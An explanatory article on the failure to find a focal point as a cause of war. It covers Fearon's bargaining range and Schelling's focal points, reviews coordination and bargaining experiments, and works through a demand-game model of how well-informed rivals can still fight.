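# Missing focal points as a cause of war

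## Why costly wars happen, and what a focal point is

A focal point is an outcome that each party expects the other to expect, because it stands out to both. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s to explain how people coordinate when they cannot talk to each other, and how people who can talk settle on one of many possible bargains. Rivers, old boundaries and equal splits often serve as focal points when two states or two people have something to divide. Sometimes two parties both prefer sharing to fighting but have no obvious way to share, which is a possible cause of war. Most work on the subject concerns states, although the philosopher Simon Goldstein has extended it to humans and advanced AI systems.

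### The bargaining range

Wars kill people and destroy property, and both sides know this before they start. Whatever division of land or power a war produces, the two sides could have agreed on it beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore insisted that an explanation of war has to show what stops leaders from finding an agreement that both would prefer to a fight. It is not enough that a leader expected a war to bring more gain than harm, since a deal might have brought the gain without the harm. Fearon set aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders whose citizens suffer the harm in their place. He thought both matter a good deal in practice, but he wanted to know whether sensible governments would ever fight. His way of posing the question has since become the usual one. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm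 Shift*, widely used textbooks have replaced the older view of war as a means to some prize with the view of war as failed bargaining.

The puzzle can be stated precisely with a small model in which two parties, A and B, dispute a pie of size 1, which may stand for territory, power or money. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and B wins with probability 1 − *p*. The war destroys a fraction *d* of the pie, and the winner takes the remaining 1 − *d*. (Powell uses this version in *War as a Commitment Problem*; Fearon instead subtracts a separate cost from each side, but the reasoning is the same.) A party's war payoff is what it can expect from fighting after the costs of war, which is *p*(1 − *d*) for A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) for B. The two payoffs add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pie.

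Now let a peaceful deal give A the share *x* and leave B with 1 − *x*. A does at least as well as it would by fighting if *x* is no smaller than *p*(1 − *d*). B does at least as well if 1 − *x* is no smaller than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is the same as saying that *x* is no larger than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). An acceptable deal has to meet both conditions:

*p*(1 − *d*) ≤ *x* ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

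The divisions between these two limits make up the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both parties prefer to war. At either limit, one party is indifferent. The upper limit multiplies out to *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*, which is *d* more than the lower limit. The width of the range is therefore *d*, the share of the pie that a war would destroy.

If two sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, then *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2. Each side's war payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A will accept any share from 0.4 upwards, and B will let A have any share up to 0.6, because that still leaves B with 0.4. Other values of *p* and *d* change the position or width of the range that both sides accept.

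| A's chance of winning (*p*) | Fraction destroyed (*d*) | A's war payoff | B's war payoff | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 to 0.525 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

If A is stronger, the range of deals both sides would accept shifts in A's favor but does not narrow. Even if B is certain to lose a war, it may get something in a deal, because it can still inflict losses on A. The width of the range depends only on how destructive the war would be, so a war that would destroy little leaves little room for a deal.

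The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon considered mild. First, there is a single true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, neither side would rather toss a coin for the whole pie than take half of it for certain. Third, the parties can divide the pie at any point. If both sides dislike risk, the range of deals they both prefer to war is wider, and some such deals would exist even if war cost nothing.

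### Why bargaining can still fail

If acceptable deals exist, something has to keep the parties from reaching one, and Fearon offered three explanations.

One explanation is private information. Each side knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate or conceal them to get better terms. Suppose that A and B both believe they would win with probability 0.7, with *d* still at 0.2. Each then expects 0.56 from a war, and no division gives both of them that much. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan could hardly correct the Russians. They had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win might have ruined its chance of winning.

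A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely accept today's terms and then demand better ones once it can, and no court will stop it. Its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Concessions can create the same problem. According to Fearon, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland in 1939 largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

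The third explanation, which Fearon found least convincing, is that some goods are indivisible. Two princes cannot each have half of the Spanish throne, for example. But states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, and in principle they could take turns or draw lots. Fearon therefore suspected that when a prize seems impossible to share, domestic politics is more to blame than the prize itself. Powell went further and argued that even when a prize is truly indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting. In his view, the obstacle is again that the parties cannot bind themselves to honour such an agreement, which makes indivisibility a kind of commitment problem.

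### Which deal?

The model shows that acceptable deals exist, but not which one the parties should choose. In the example with *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, nothing favours a share of 0.45 for A over a share of 0.58, although the difference may amount to a province. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, applies the model to a border. If the existing border already lies inside the range, it should stay where it is, because neither side would fight to move it and any move would take land from one of them. But suppose the border gives A 0.8 of the territory. B then holds 0.2 and would rather fight for an expected 0.4. A would rather give up land than fight, so the border should shift without a war. A's share will end up between 0.4 and 0.6, but Slantchev acknowledges that the model does not determine where.

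A theorist can get a definite answer by adding a rule about who makes the final offer. Powell lets B make a single offer that A must take or leave. If B knows A's war payoff, 0.4, it offers A exactly that and keeps the rest. If A makes the offer instead, A gets 0.6. The whole gain from avoiding war therefore goes to the side that makes the final offer, but in a real crisis no one has the authority to decide which side that is.

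Without such a rule, the parties face a difficulty that Schelling described in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), well before Fearon. Suppose A demands 0.55. B has a reason to hold out because it knows A would accept 0.4 rather than fight, and A has a reason to hold out because it knows B would grant 0.6. The same is true of any other figure in the range, so there is "no resting place," as Schelling put it. At least one side would retreat from any given figure if it had to, and the other side knows this. Each side concedes only if it thinks the other will not, and each is trying to guess what the other is guessing.

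His answer in that essay was to bind oneself in advance. For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He can then truthfully say that he will go no higher, and the seller can only accept that price or refuse it. The tactic benefits whoever uses it first. If the buyer and the seller simultaneously bind themselves to incompatible prices, there is no sale, even though both wanted one.

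Game theory also shows why reasoning alone does not settle the matter. In a demand game, A and B each name a share at the same time, and they fight if the two demands add up to more than the whole. If A expects B to demand 0.53, A should demand 0.47, because a smaller demand gives land away and a larger one starts a war worth only 0.4 to A. Likewise, if B expects A to demand 0.47, B should demand 0.53. This pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each party is doing the best it can given what the other does. But 0.42 and 0.58 also form an equilibrium, as does every other exact division in the range. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that when a game has a single equilibrium, it is the only prediction that rational players could all believe. When a game has many, that argument cannot pick one out, so the players need some other reason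 to expect the same one.

### Meeting in New York

Schelling's best-known example of what such a reason might be involves almost no conflict. You have to meet someone in New York City on a certain day, but you haven't agreed on a place or time and can't contact each other. The other person has the same instructions. Any street corner would do, as long as you both went there. Schelling put this question to an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut, and reported their answers in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon (Schelling, 1980, a later edition).

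Each of these people needed a place that both would recognise as the obvious choice. Predicting where a stranger usually goes would not have helped, since the stranger was busy predicting them. Grand Central did not have to be more comfortable or closer than anywhere else. It had salience, the quality of standing out from the alternatives, whether or not that quality affects anyone's payoff. A place is a focal point only if it stands out to both people and each expects the other to see it that way.

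Which place stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling suspected that his respondents chose Grand Central partly because of where they lived, since the trains from New Haven run there. A group from another country might well have met somewhere else, or not met at all. He also remarked that ordinary people lost in a circular area might go to its centre, but that only the mathematically trained would expect to find each other at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. A place is easier to agree on if it is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who picked the house all met, while the four who picked crossroads went to four different ones. These trials were small and, in Schelling's word, unscientific, so they illustrate the idea but do not show how widely it applies.

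When the parties have something to divide, they need a focal division, such as a river border or an equal split. The division has to be obvious and also acceptable to both sides, which depends on the costs and likely outcome of a war. In the example with evenly matched sides, 0.5 is easy to think of and lies in the middle of the range. If A had a 90 per cent chance of winning, however, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92, and A would rather fight than take half. Three quarters, four fifths and nine tenths all fall inside that range, and it is hard to see why both sides would choose the same one.

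The people in the New York problem also cannot talk to each other, but governments usually can. In tacit bargaining, the parties cannot communicate, or can do so only through their actions. Drivers jockeying in a traffic jam bargain tacitly, as do neighbours who are not on speaking terms. In explicit bargaining, the parties can talk and make offers. Much diplomacy falls in between, since governments hint, manoeuvre and make speeches for their rivals to overhear.

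Schelling concluded that even explicit bargaining requires the parties' expectations to converge. He conceded that focal points seem unnecessary once people can talk, since two people who can telephone each other don't need Grand Central. But parties to a dispute, unlike two people trying to meet, disagree about which outcome they want. A can propose 0.55, and B will still know that A would settle for less. Talking lets the parties name any division, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to stop at it. Schelling supported his conclusion with games in which people divided money or land without talking.

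If he was right, wars can happen that Fearon's three explanations do not obviously cover. Suppose both sides know *p* and *d*, each trusts the other to keep an agreement, and they can cut the pie anywhere. Each may still hold out for more than the other will give, expecting the other to yield first. The resulting war would be a coordination failure, a bad outcome that arises because the parties acted on different expectations, although better outcomes were open to both. The claim is that a dispute can turn violent because no division in the bargaining range stands out to both sides. Scholars can argue over whether this is a separate cause of war or one of Fearon's causes in another form.

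## How an obvious division settles a dispute

### Two commanders and a river

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, supported his account of focal divisions with puzzles, including one about avoiding a war. Two commanders have forces at different points on a map, X and Y. Each wants to occupy as much land as he can but wants to avoid a battle, and knows the same is true of the other. They cannot communicate. Each must order his troops to take up a line and fight anyone who opposes them, and once the orders have gone out, the outcome depends only on the two lines. If the lines overlap, the troops meet and fight, which hurts both sides. Schelling assumed that they would also clash if the lines left a sizeable gap. The commanders avoid a clash only by choosing the same line, or very nearly the same. Each then keeps the land on his side, even if one side's land is far better.

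Schelling gave the puzzle to an informal sample of people, using a map that showed a river and several roads. Of the 22 people commanding X's forces, 14 drew their line exactly along the river, and so did 14 of those commanding Y's. The 15 people who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. If each X commander in this group is paired with each Y commander, 55 of the 56 pairings end in a battle. A commander who ignored the river had almost no chance of picking the same line as his opponent, however sensible his choice.

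Even with the river as an obvious border, only about four in ten of all the possible pairings of an X with a Y avoid war. That is still far better than chance, since two people with nothing to guide them would hardly ever draw the same line on a map.

People found money easier to divide. In a demand game, two people each claimed a share of $100, and both got nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Of the 40 players, 36 claimed $50. Two others claimed $49 and $49.99, which would also have been safe with a partner who claimed $50.

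Knowing people's incomes can make a proportional split more obvious than an even one, as a puzzle about tax shows. Two people have yearly incomes of $100 and $150 and must together pay $25. Each writes down how much he will pay. If the two amounts add up to at least $25, each pays what he wrote, but if they fall short, each has to pay the full $25. Arithmetically, this is the same as dividing a $25 refund between two people who have each already paid $25. Most people nevertheless followed the incomes: 7 of the 10 with the lower income offered $10, and 5 of the 6 with the higher income offered $15. Schelling then tried a version with further facts about family size, spending habits and so on. These made the proportional split stand out less, and most people on both sides went back to offering half.

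A suggestion from outside can have the same effect. In another puzzle, one person loses $16 and another finds it. If they cannot agree on a reward, both lose the money. The owner offers $2, the finder wants half, and the referee tells them to stop arguing and write down their final claims. Before they do, a well-known mediator suggests to each that the owner should get about two thirds and the finder one third, or $11 and $5 in round figures. The mediator leaves without waiting for a reply. All eight people playing the owner and all seven playing the finder wrote down the mediator's figures. The mediator had no power over either side, but no other pair of numbers had a better chance of adding up to $16.

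### What makes a division stand out

Schelling thought that finding such a clue takes more imagination than logic, and suspected that poets might be better at it than logicians. Still, several features recur in the answers.

A division can be obvious because it is unique. If a map has one river and several roads, the river is the better line for separating two armies. The roads would allow a fairer division of the land, but the commanders would have to guess which one to use. Schelling guessed that on a symmetrical map without landmarks, people might cut the territory in half along a diagonal. An irregular map rules that out because there is no single obvious way to halve it.

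Simplicity matters for much the same reason. In the tax puzzle, there is only one proportional split, which makes it easier for two people to choose it without talking. There are decent arguments for making the richer person pay more than a proportional share, but there are endless ways to graduate a tax, and none is obvious enough for both people to choose it independently. The mediator's advice was also easier to follow because it used round figures, whereas an exact two-to-one division of $16 would be $10.67 and $5.33.

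People also tend to leave things as they are. In one game, the first player gets a sheet of paper marked with an X and the second gets a blank sheet. The first may erase the X, and the second may draw one. If exactly one sheet ends up with an X, its holder wins $3 and the other player wins $2. The players can reach that result by both acting or by both doing nothing. Eighteen of the 22 people who started with the X left it alone, and 14 of the 19 with a blank sheet left it blank, although this gave them the smaller prize.

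A first proposal can also become a focal point, even if nobody has accepted it. Schelling tested this with a game in which two players each chose one of five letters and won something only if they chose the same one. The letters paid different amounts, and neither player knew what they were worth to the other. One player proposed R, the letter that paid him most, and the referee then banned further communication. Eight of the nine people who heard the proposal chose R, as did most of those who made it. The players had no reason to think R was fair, but it was the only letter that stood out.

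In all these games, a player may have to accept less than he would like. The clearest example is a game in which three people, A, B and C, must all write the three letters in the same order. The player whose letter comes first gets $3, the second gets $2 and the third gets $1. Fourteen of the 16 people playing C wrote ABC, putting themselves last. Schelling considered the outcomes of such games fairly arbitrary, including the equal split. He pointed out that meeting a kidnapper halfway over a ransom is not especially fair, but half is still the easiest fraction to agree on.

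### Stopping places in open negotiation

Schelling argues that focal divisions matter even when governments can talk, largely because of how each side interprets the other's concessions. Suppose a negotiator has been demanding 60 per cent and drops to 50. An even split is a natural place to stop, so he can hope the other side will believe he means to stay there. If he goes one point further, to 49, the other side will see no reason for him to stop there rather than at 48 or 45, and will wait for him to concede more.

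An obvious boundary can also settle a dispute over land. Troops who retreat to a river can expect the enemy to think they will make a stand there. If they retreat a few miles past it, the enemy has no more reason to expect them to stop at one place than at the next. Schelling summed up the case for stopping at such a boundary with the question "If not here, where?" The boundary also helps the advancing side, which can push its opponent back to the river without seeming to want the whole country.

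He thought real negotiations supported this. Car dealers take the odd dollars off a price, and people who are close to a deal split the difference. Governments considered many formulas for funding the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which helped war-damaged countries, and settled on a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. A few years after the Second World War, several oil-producing countries in the Middle East quickly reached the same 50–50 division of royalties. None of these cases is decisive. For example, the United States had wanted the 1 per cent formula and may simply have got its way.

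Schelling knew that a settlement can have several explanations. Two people who divide $100 equally after a discussion may think it fair, or they may be equally strong bargainers. He replied that people also settle on $50 when they cannot discuss anything, which shows that they can recognise an obvious division and count on each other to recognise it. This is good evidence that the ability exists, but weaker evidence of how much it matters once people can talk. Schelling accepted that the pull of a focal point is probably weaker then.

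He also had a more formal argument, which *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) sets out before testing it. Suppose that two parties can negotiate until midnight and that both can change their offers up to the last second. In that last second, neither has time to respond to the other, so they are back in tacit bargaining. If both know that they would then divide the territory at the river, neither has any reason to accept less than that beforehand, and the hours of talk don't change the outcome. The argument requires a fixed deadline, which many international crises lack, and both parties must know how the tacit bargaining would end.

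Where focal divisions do matter in open negotiation, some of the bargaining happens before anyone makes an offer. A committee dividing an organisation's "dues" will think of different precedents from one dividing "taxes." In the tax puzzle, the person with the lower income would want everyone to look at the incomes, while the other would benefit from bringing up as many other facts as possible.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to limited war, in which both sides restrict where they fight, which weapons they use or what they target. The armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas on each other, and he thought "no gas" was almost the only rule they could have reached with so little communication. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. In Korea, both sides could likewise recognise the difference between atomic weapons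 and all others, but a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to establish. Schelling thought the fact that these limits had held was better evidence that wars can be limited than anything in his puzzles.

### Why equal splits are hard to interpret

Later researchers turned the puzzles into controlled experiments with real payments. In such experiments, people may choose an equal split for its own sake. In their survey of this work, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) therefore distinguish between cues in the payoffs and cues in labels, such as a letter or a position on a screen. Players may like equality or a large total payoff, but hardly anyone prefers a particular letter for its own sake, so a label that changes what people do has probably helped them guess each other's choice.

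The ultimatum game suggests that people may choose an equal split for reasons other than coordination. One person proposes a division of some money, and the other either accepts it or leaves both of them with nothing. If the second person cared only about money, he would accept any amount. In practice, an equal split is often the most common offer, and people often reject offers below a fifth of the total. Someone who rejects $15 out of $100 knows what the other person has proposed, so a failure to coordinate cannot explain the refusal. He may be angry or dislike inequality. The 36 people who claimed $50 in Schelling's demand game may have had similar feelings, as well as a good guess about what their partner would claim.

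Equality can also mean different things. In experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues, two people with prizes of different values bargained over 100 lottery points. Each point gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning his own prize. If one person could win $20 and the other $5, 50 points each would give them equal chances, but equal expected winnings would require 20 points for the first and 80 for the second. The division the players found obvious depended on what they knew. According to Isoni and colleagues, people mostly split the points evenly when each knew only the value of his own prize, but often moved towards equal expected winnings when both knew both values.

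In an experiment by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, players' demands became less compatible when there was a plausible alternative to an equal split. Two players each got four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, which the players had to divide by each writing down a demand. When both held two aces, 95 per cent of them demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other only one, £7.50 and £2.50 was also a plausible division. About half of the players in each position still demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded £2.50, but only 12 per cent of those with three aces demanded £7.50. Another 24 per cent of those with three aces demanded £6, a compromise that left both players with nothing if the other demanded £5.

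### Small conflicts of interest

The most damaging result for Schelling's theory came from Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. They used a game in which each of two players prefers a different outcome, but both prefer either outcome to a failure to coordinate. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. It is close to the simplest possible model of two parties who would rather share than fight but disagree about how to share.

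In an experiment by Crawford and colleagues, two players each chose X or Y and were paid only if they chose the same one. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent of people chose X, so two people picked at random would have matched 64 per cent of the time. When X instead paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y reversed these amounts, the chance of a match fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected if both players had tossed coins. The chance was 46 per cent with payments of $6 and $5, and 47 per cent with $10 and $5.

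When only ten cents was at stake, players who would earn more from X chose it less often than the other players did. When more money was at stake, most players in both positions chose the option that paid them more. In both cases, the players ended up with different choices. Crawford and colleagues concluded that labels lose much of their effect once the payoffs differ even slightly.

Schelling had tried almost the same game with heads and tails. Heads paid $3 to one player and $2 to the other, and tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of the 22 people who would have earned more from heads chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who would have earned more from tails. Schelling presented this as a success, and it does show that people will accept the smaller prize. But if players from the two groups had been paired at random, they would have matched only about 58 per cent of the time. His results are therefore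 closer to the later ones than they first appear.

In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger stakes made people more likely to choose the obvious label when both players earned the same amount, but did not help when the amounts differed. They divided all the payments by ten in one condition and tripled them in another. All of these sums were small, so the experiment does not show how people behave when failing to coordinate would mean war. It is still evidence against the idea that parties always coordinate better when more is at stake.

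The number of people making the decision may also matter. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng had some participants play as teams of two, and the teams chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close. Isoni and colleagues see this as relevant to Schelling's argument, since many of his examples concern decisions by committees.

### Dividing objects instead of matching labels

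Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues suspected that a choice between X and Y did not feel much like bargaining, so in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (2013) they designed a game in which two players sit on opposite sides of a "table," a nine-by-nine grid on a computer screen. Discs with money values lie on the grid. Each player claims discs without seeing what the other claims. If no disc is claimed by both, each player keeps what he claimed. If they both claim any of the same discs, they get nothing.

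In some games, each player was closer to a different disc. In others, both discs were equally far from the two players, so distance could not help them decide. The values were the same in both versions, so the difference in results shows how much an obvious division helps. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to collect, as Isoni and colleagues report in their survey.

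| Values of the two discs | Both discs equally far from the players | One disc closer to each player |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| £6 and £5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| £8 and £3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| £10 and £1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

When the discs had equal values, the players did very well by each taking the nearer one. With values of £6 and £5, about half of that benefit disappeared, although more than three quarters of the players on each side still claimed the nearer disc, even on the side where it was worth less. With £8 and £3 the benefit was small, and with £10 and £1 it was too small to distinguish from chance. Conflict of interest weakened the focal division gradually, whereas in the game with X and Y it had removed the focal point's effect at once.

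Both experiments have the same basic structure, so the framing must account for much of the contrast. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) suggests several reasons. In a matching game, a player sees two complete outcomes, each visibly better for one person than the other, and has to choose the same one as his partner. At the table, he thinks about what he will take and has to choose something different from his partner. The letter X is an arbitrary addition to an option that would make sense without it, whereas closeness connects a particular disc with a particular player and may remind people of ownership.

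Myerson has shown how ownership can work as a focal point. In his example, two people are near an asset worth 99 to either of them, and each must either claim it or defer. A lone claimant gets the asset, but if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In one equilibrium the first person claims and the second defers, and in another they do the reverse. Myerson interprets the first equilibrium as a society in which the asset belongs to the first person. Even if the second person resents this and cares nothing about justice, she does better by deferring as long as she expects the owner to claim, because she would lose 1 in a fight. If closeness suggests to both players who owns which disc, they also know who should claim and who should defer.

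Other experiments also suggest that people coordinate more easily when a cue singles out one of the players. Russell Cooper and his colleagues studied a battle of the sexes game in which one outcome paid 600 points to the first player and 200 to the second, and the other outcome reversed these payoffs. In the plain game, pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 62 per cent when the first player moved first, even though the second player could not see the move. The order of moves did not affect the payoffs, but it made the first player more prominent. With a single non-binding message from the first player, pairs reached that outcome 96 per cent of the time.

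The division people accept also depends on who is playing. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing gave participants in India and the United States a choice of three options: one that favoured the first player, one that favoured the second, and one that paid both the same. When the experimenters made an unequal option stand out, Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow the cue. Americans responded more strongly when the equal option stood out.

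### Is it the conflict or the inequality?

In a battle of the sexes, one player gets less money than the other, and the players also want different outcomes. Either could stop them from coordinating. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates the two. A couple have agreed to eat pizza but not on which of two restaurants to go to. The wife will enjoy the meal more than the husband wherever they meet, so their payoffs are unequal, but neither of them prefers one restaurant to the other. Players coordinated more often in this game than in a battle of the sexes, even when one stood to get £17 and the other £4. People apparently accept a smaller share as long as no alternative would have given them the larger one. Borders rarely meet this condition, since almost any border could have been drawn a few miles over to give either side more land.

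In most experiments, both players know how much each outcome is worth to the other. Real negotiators seldom do. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) thought that this lack of information might help negotiators, because people who cannot see that their interests conflict might pay more attention to the obvious division. In their experiment, 118 participants each played 30 games at the table. In some games they knew what both discs were worth to both players, in others they knew only their own values, and in others they knew the two possible values but not which disc had which.

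When the discs had equal values and one lay near each player, randomly chosen pairs would have coordinated 80 per cent of the time. The rate was 58 per cent when the values were £10 and £11 and players knew that their interests conflicted, and 52 per cent when they knew only their own values. Players found this private information hard to ignore, even though it didn't help them predict what the other player would do. About two thirds of those who claimed a single disc took the one worth more to them, and more than four fifths did when the difference in value was large. Players who knew neither value did better, at 64 per cent, but still worse than with equal values. Uncertainty about each other's interests does not seem to make a focal division more effective.

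The same experiment showed that an obvious division can keep people from choosing a better one. In one game, each player would have earned £10 from the nearer disc and £11 from the farther one. Pairs coordinated 66 per cent of the time when the discs were equally far away, but only 56 per cent of the time when one was near each player. Some took the nearer disc because it was obvious, while others took the farther one because it was better for both.

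### Thinking as individuals and thinking as a team

Researchers have two main explanations for these patterns. One is "level-*k*" reasoning, in which a person works out the best reply to a naive opponent and perhaps goes one or two steps further. A naive player takes whatever pays him most, so the best reply is to give way. The best reply to someone who gives way is to take the better option. Two people who reason the same number of steps will therefore both take the better option or both give way, and so fail to coordinate. This could explain why the players in the experiment with X and Y often did worse than chance. On this theory, labels affect a player's choice only between options that pay the same.

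In "team reasoning," each person asks what the two of them should do together and then does his part. Someone who thinks this way will take the smaller share if the obvious division assigns it to him. Schelling's view was closer to team reasoning.

Because both theories often predict the same behaviour, Isoni and colleagues changed the rules of the table game in their 2025 study to tell them apart. In the new version, players keep the discs that only they have claimed, and any disc claimed by both is lost. A player therefore never loses by claiming everything, since he gains any disc his opponent leaves and could not have kept the others anyway. But if both players claim everything, they both end up with nothing. A level-*k* reasoner at any level above the naive one should claim everything, whereas a team reasoner should claim about half.

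A hundred people each played 24 such games. In each game, between 35 and 63 per cent of them claimed every disc, and a majority did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed a share that fitted the least unequal way of dividing all the discs. Over the whole session, 41 people mostly claimed everything and 45 mostly claimed such a share. Only 27 made the same kind of claim in every game, so most people seem capable of more than one way of thinking.

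Players who limited themselves to one of these shares clearly favoured the nearer discs. When no equal division was possible and the nearer discs were worth less, 68 per cent of such claims were for the smaller share. A dislike of inequality does not easily explain this, because a player who minded being behind could have claimed the other's discs as well and removed the other's advantage at no cost to himself. However, an obvious division raised the share of the money that players could expect to collect only slightly, from 40 to 43 per cent. Many people were willing to follow a focal division, but this helped them little when the other player claimed everything.

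### Bargaining with communication

These experiments all kept the players silent. In the 2014 experiment, Isoni and colleagues let players bargain for up to 90 seconds. Each player saw the other's claims on the screen as they were made, and could change their own as often as they liked. They reached an agreement when both ticked a box to accept the current claims. If time ran out while they were still claiming the same disc, they got nothing. Across two sets of sessions, with 144 and 168 participants, 156 pairs played each of the games below.

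| Values of the two discs | Pairs who got nothing, discs equally far away | Pairs who got nothing, one disc near each player | Pairs in which each player took the nearer disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 1% | 1% | 87% |
| £6 and £5 | 3% | 3% | 64% |
| £8 and £3 | 21% | 24% | 41% |

Players who could communicate rarely failed when the discs had equal or nearly equal values, so an obvious division did not make failure any rarer, but it did influence who got more. With discs worth £6 and £5, each player took the nearer disc in 64 per cent of pairs and the farther one in about a third. When the values were £8 and £3, closeness had no reliable effect on who got more. More than a fifth of those pairs got nothing, and they failed about as often with an obvious division as without one.

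Other games in the same experiment showed how much the players valued equality. In one, they could have £5 each, but if each took the nearer discs, one would get £7 and the other £3. None of the 72 pairs agreed on £7 and £3. But players usually would not give up money to be equal. When the discs were worth £4, £3 and £4, only 7 per cent of pairs took £4 each and left the third disc. Nearly 79 per cent gave one player £7 and the other £4, and 14 per cent failed to agree.

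These results support only part of what Schelling believed about explicit bargaining. Incidental features such as position helped players choose between two divisions that were equally good in other respects, but an equal split outweighed those features. They also did not help pairs who disagreed about a large difference reach agreement. The results do not show whether equal splits worked so well because both players expected them or because both liked them.

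The experiment also differs from a dispute between states in ways that could support either side of the argument. The players knew the value of every disc, could trust the computer to carry out any agreement, and had only 90 seconds to reach one. They met the same three opponents repeatedly over 18 games, sometimes with the advantage and sometimes without it, which may have made them less aggressive. They also could not cut a disc in half or compensate each other, whereas two governments dividing territories worth £8 and £3 could move the border until each side had £5.50.

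## How fighting can follow when no division stands out

### Two demands and a risk of war

In the experiments, people often failed to coordinate when they disagreed over a few pounds. In the demand game, the same kind of failure could start a war between two sides that know everything about each other's strength. Suppose again that A and B are evenly matched, and that a war would destroy a fifth of the pie, so each expects 0.4 from fighting. Every exact division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is an equilibrium, so neither side can work out how much to demand from the rules and payoffs alone.

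Suppose each side is considering just two demands, 0.45 and 0.55. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B demands 0.45 | B demands 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| A demands 0.55 | 0.55, 0.45 | War: 0.40, 0.40 |

If one side demands 0.55 and the other 0.45, they divide the pie exactly. If both demand 0.45, they avoid war, but a tenth of the pie is wasted because neither claims it. If both demand 0.55, they fight, and each expects less than the 0.45 it could have had by demanding less.

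A should demand 0.45 if it expects B to demand 0.55, and 0.55 if it expects B to demand 0.45. The same is true for B. This gives two peaceful equilibria, one better for A and the other better for B, and because the sides are evenly matched, neither has more reason than the other to give way. The only equilibrium in which both sides use the same strategy is a mixed one, where neither can be sure what the other will demand.

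Let *h* be the probability that B makes the higher demand. If A demands 0.45, it gets 0.45 whatever B does. If A demands 0.55, it gets 0.4 with probability *h* and 0.55 otherwise, an average of 0.55 − 0.15*h*. The two demands are equally good for A when *h* is 2/3. If *h* were higher, A would always demand 0.45, and if it were lower, A would always demand 0.55. The same calculation holds for B. In the mixed equilibrium, each side therefore demands 0.55 with probability 2/3, and war breaks out when both do, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. This happens even though both sides know *p* and *d* and would have preferred an equal split, which would have given each of them 0.5 instead of an average of 0.45.

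The 2/3 is better understood as how confident each side is that the other will ask for more, because governments do not choose their demands at random. A is uncertain about what B will do next but knows everything else about B.

Suppose the two sides can also demand 0.5. If both expect an equal split, war does not occur, because demanding 0.55 would start a war worth 0.4 and demanding 0.45 would give land away. But the equal split prevents a war only if each side expects the other to expect it. If A still believes that B will demand 0.55 with probability 2/3 and 0.45 with probability 1/3, demanding 0.5 gives A an average of only 0.43. That is less than the 0.45 A would get by demanding 0.45, and no other demand would give A a higher average.

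Other equilibria are even more violent. In Myerson's game, two rivals can each claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if they fight. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims the asset with probability 0.99, so they fight about 98 per cent of the time and on average gain nothing. Myerson interprets this as a society with ill-defined property rights. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of economic models of conflict, note that the demand game also has an equilibrium in which both sides demand everything and always fight. If A expects B to demand everything, fighting is the best A can do. They add that when both sides know all the payoffs, peaceful equilibria always exist too. The demand game therefore shows that well-informed sides can go to war, but not that they are likely to.

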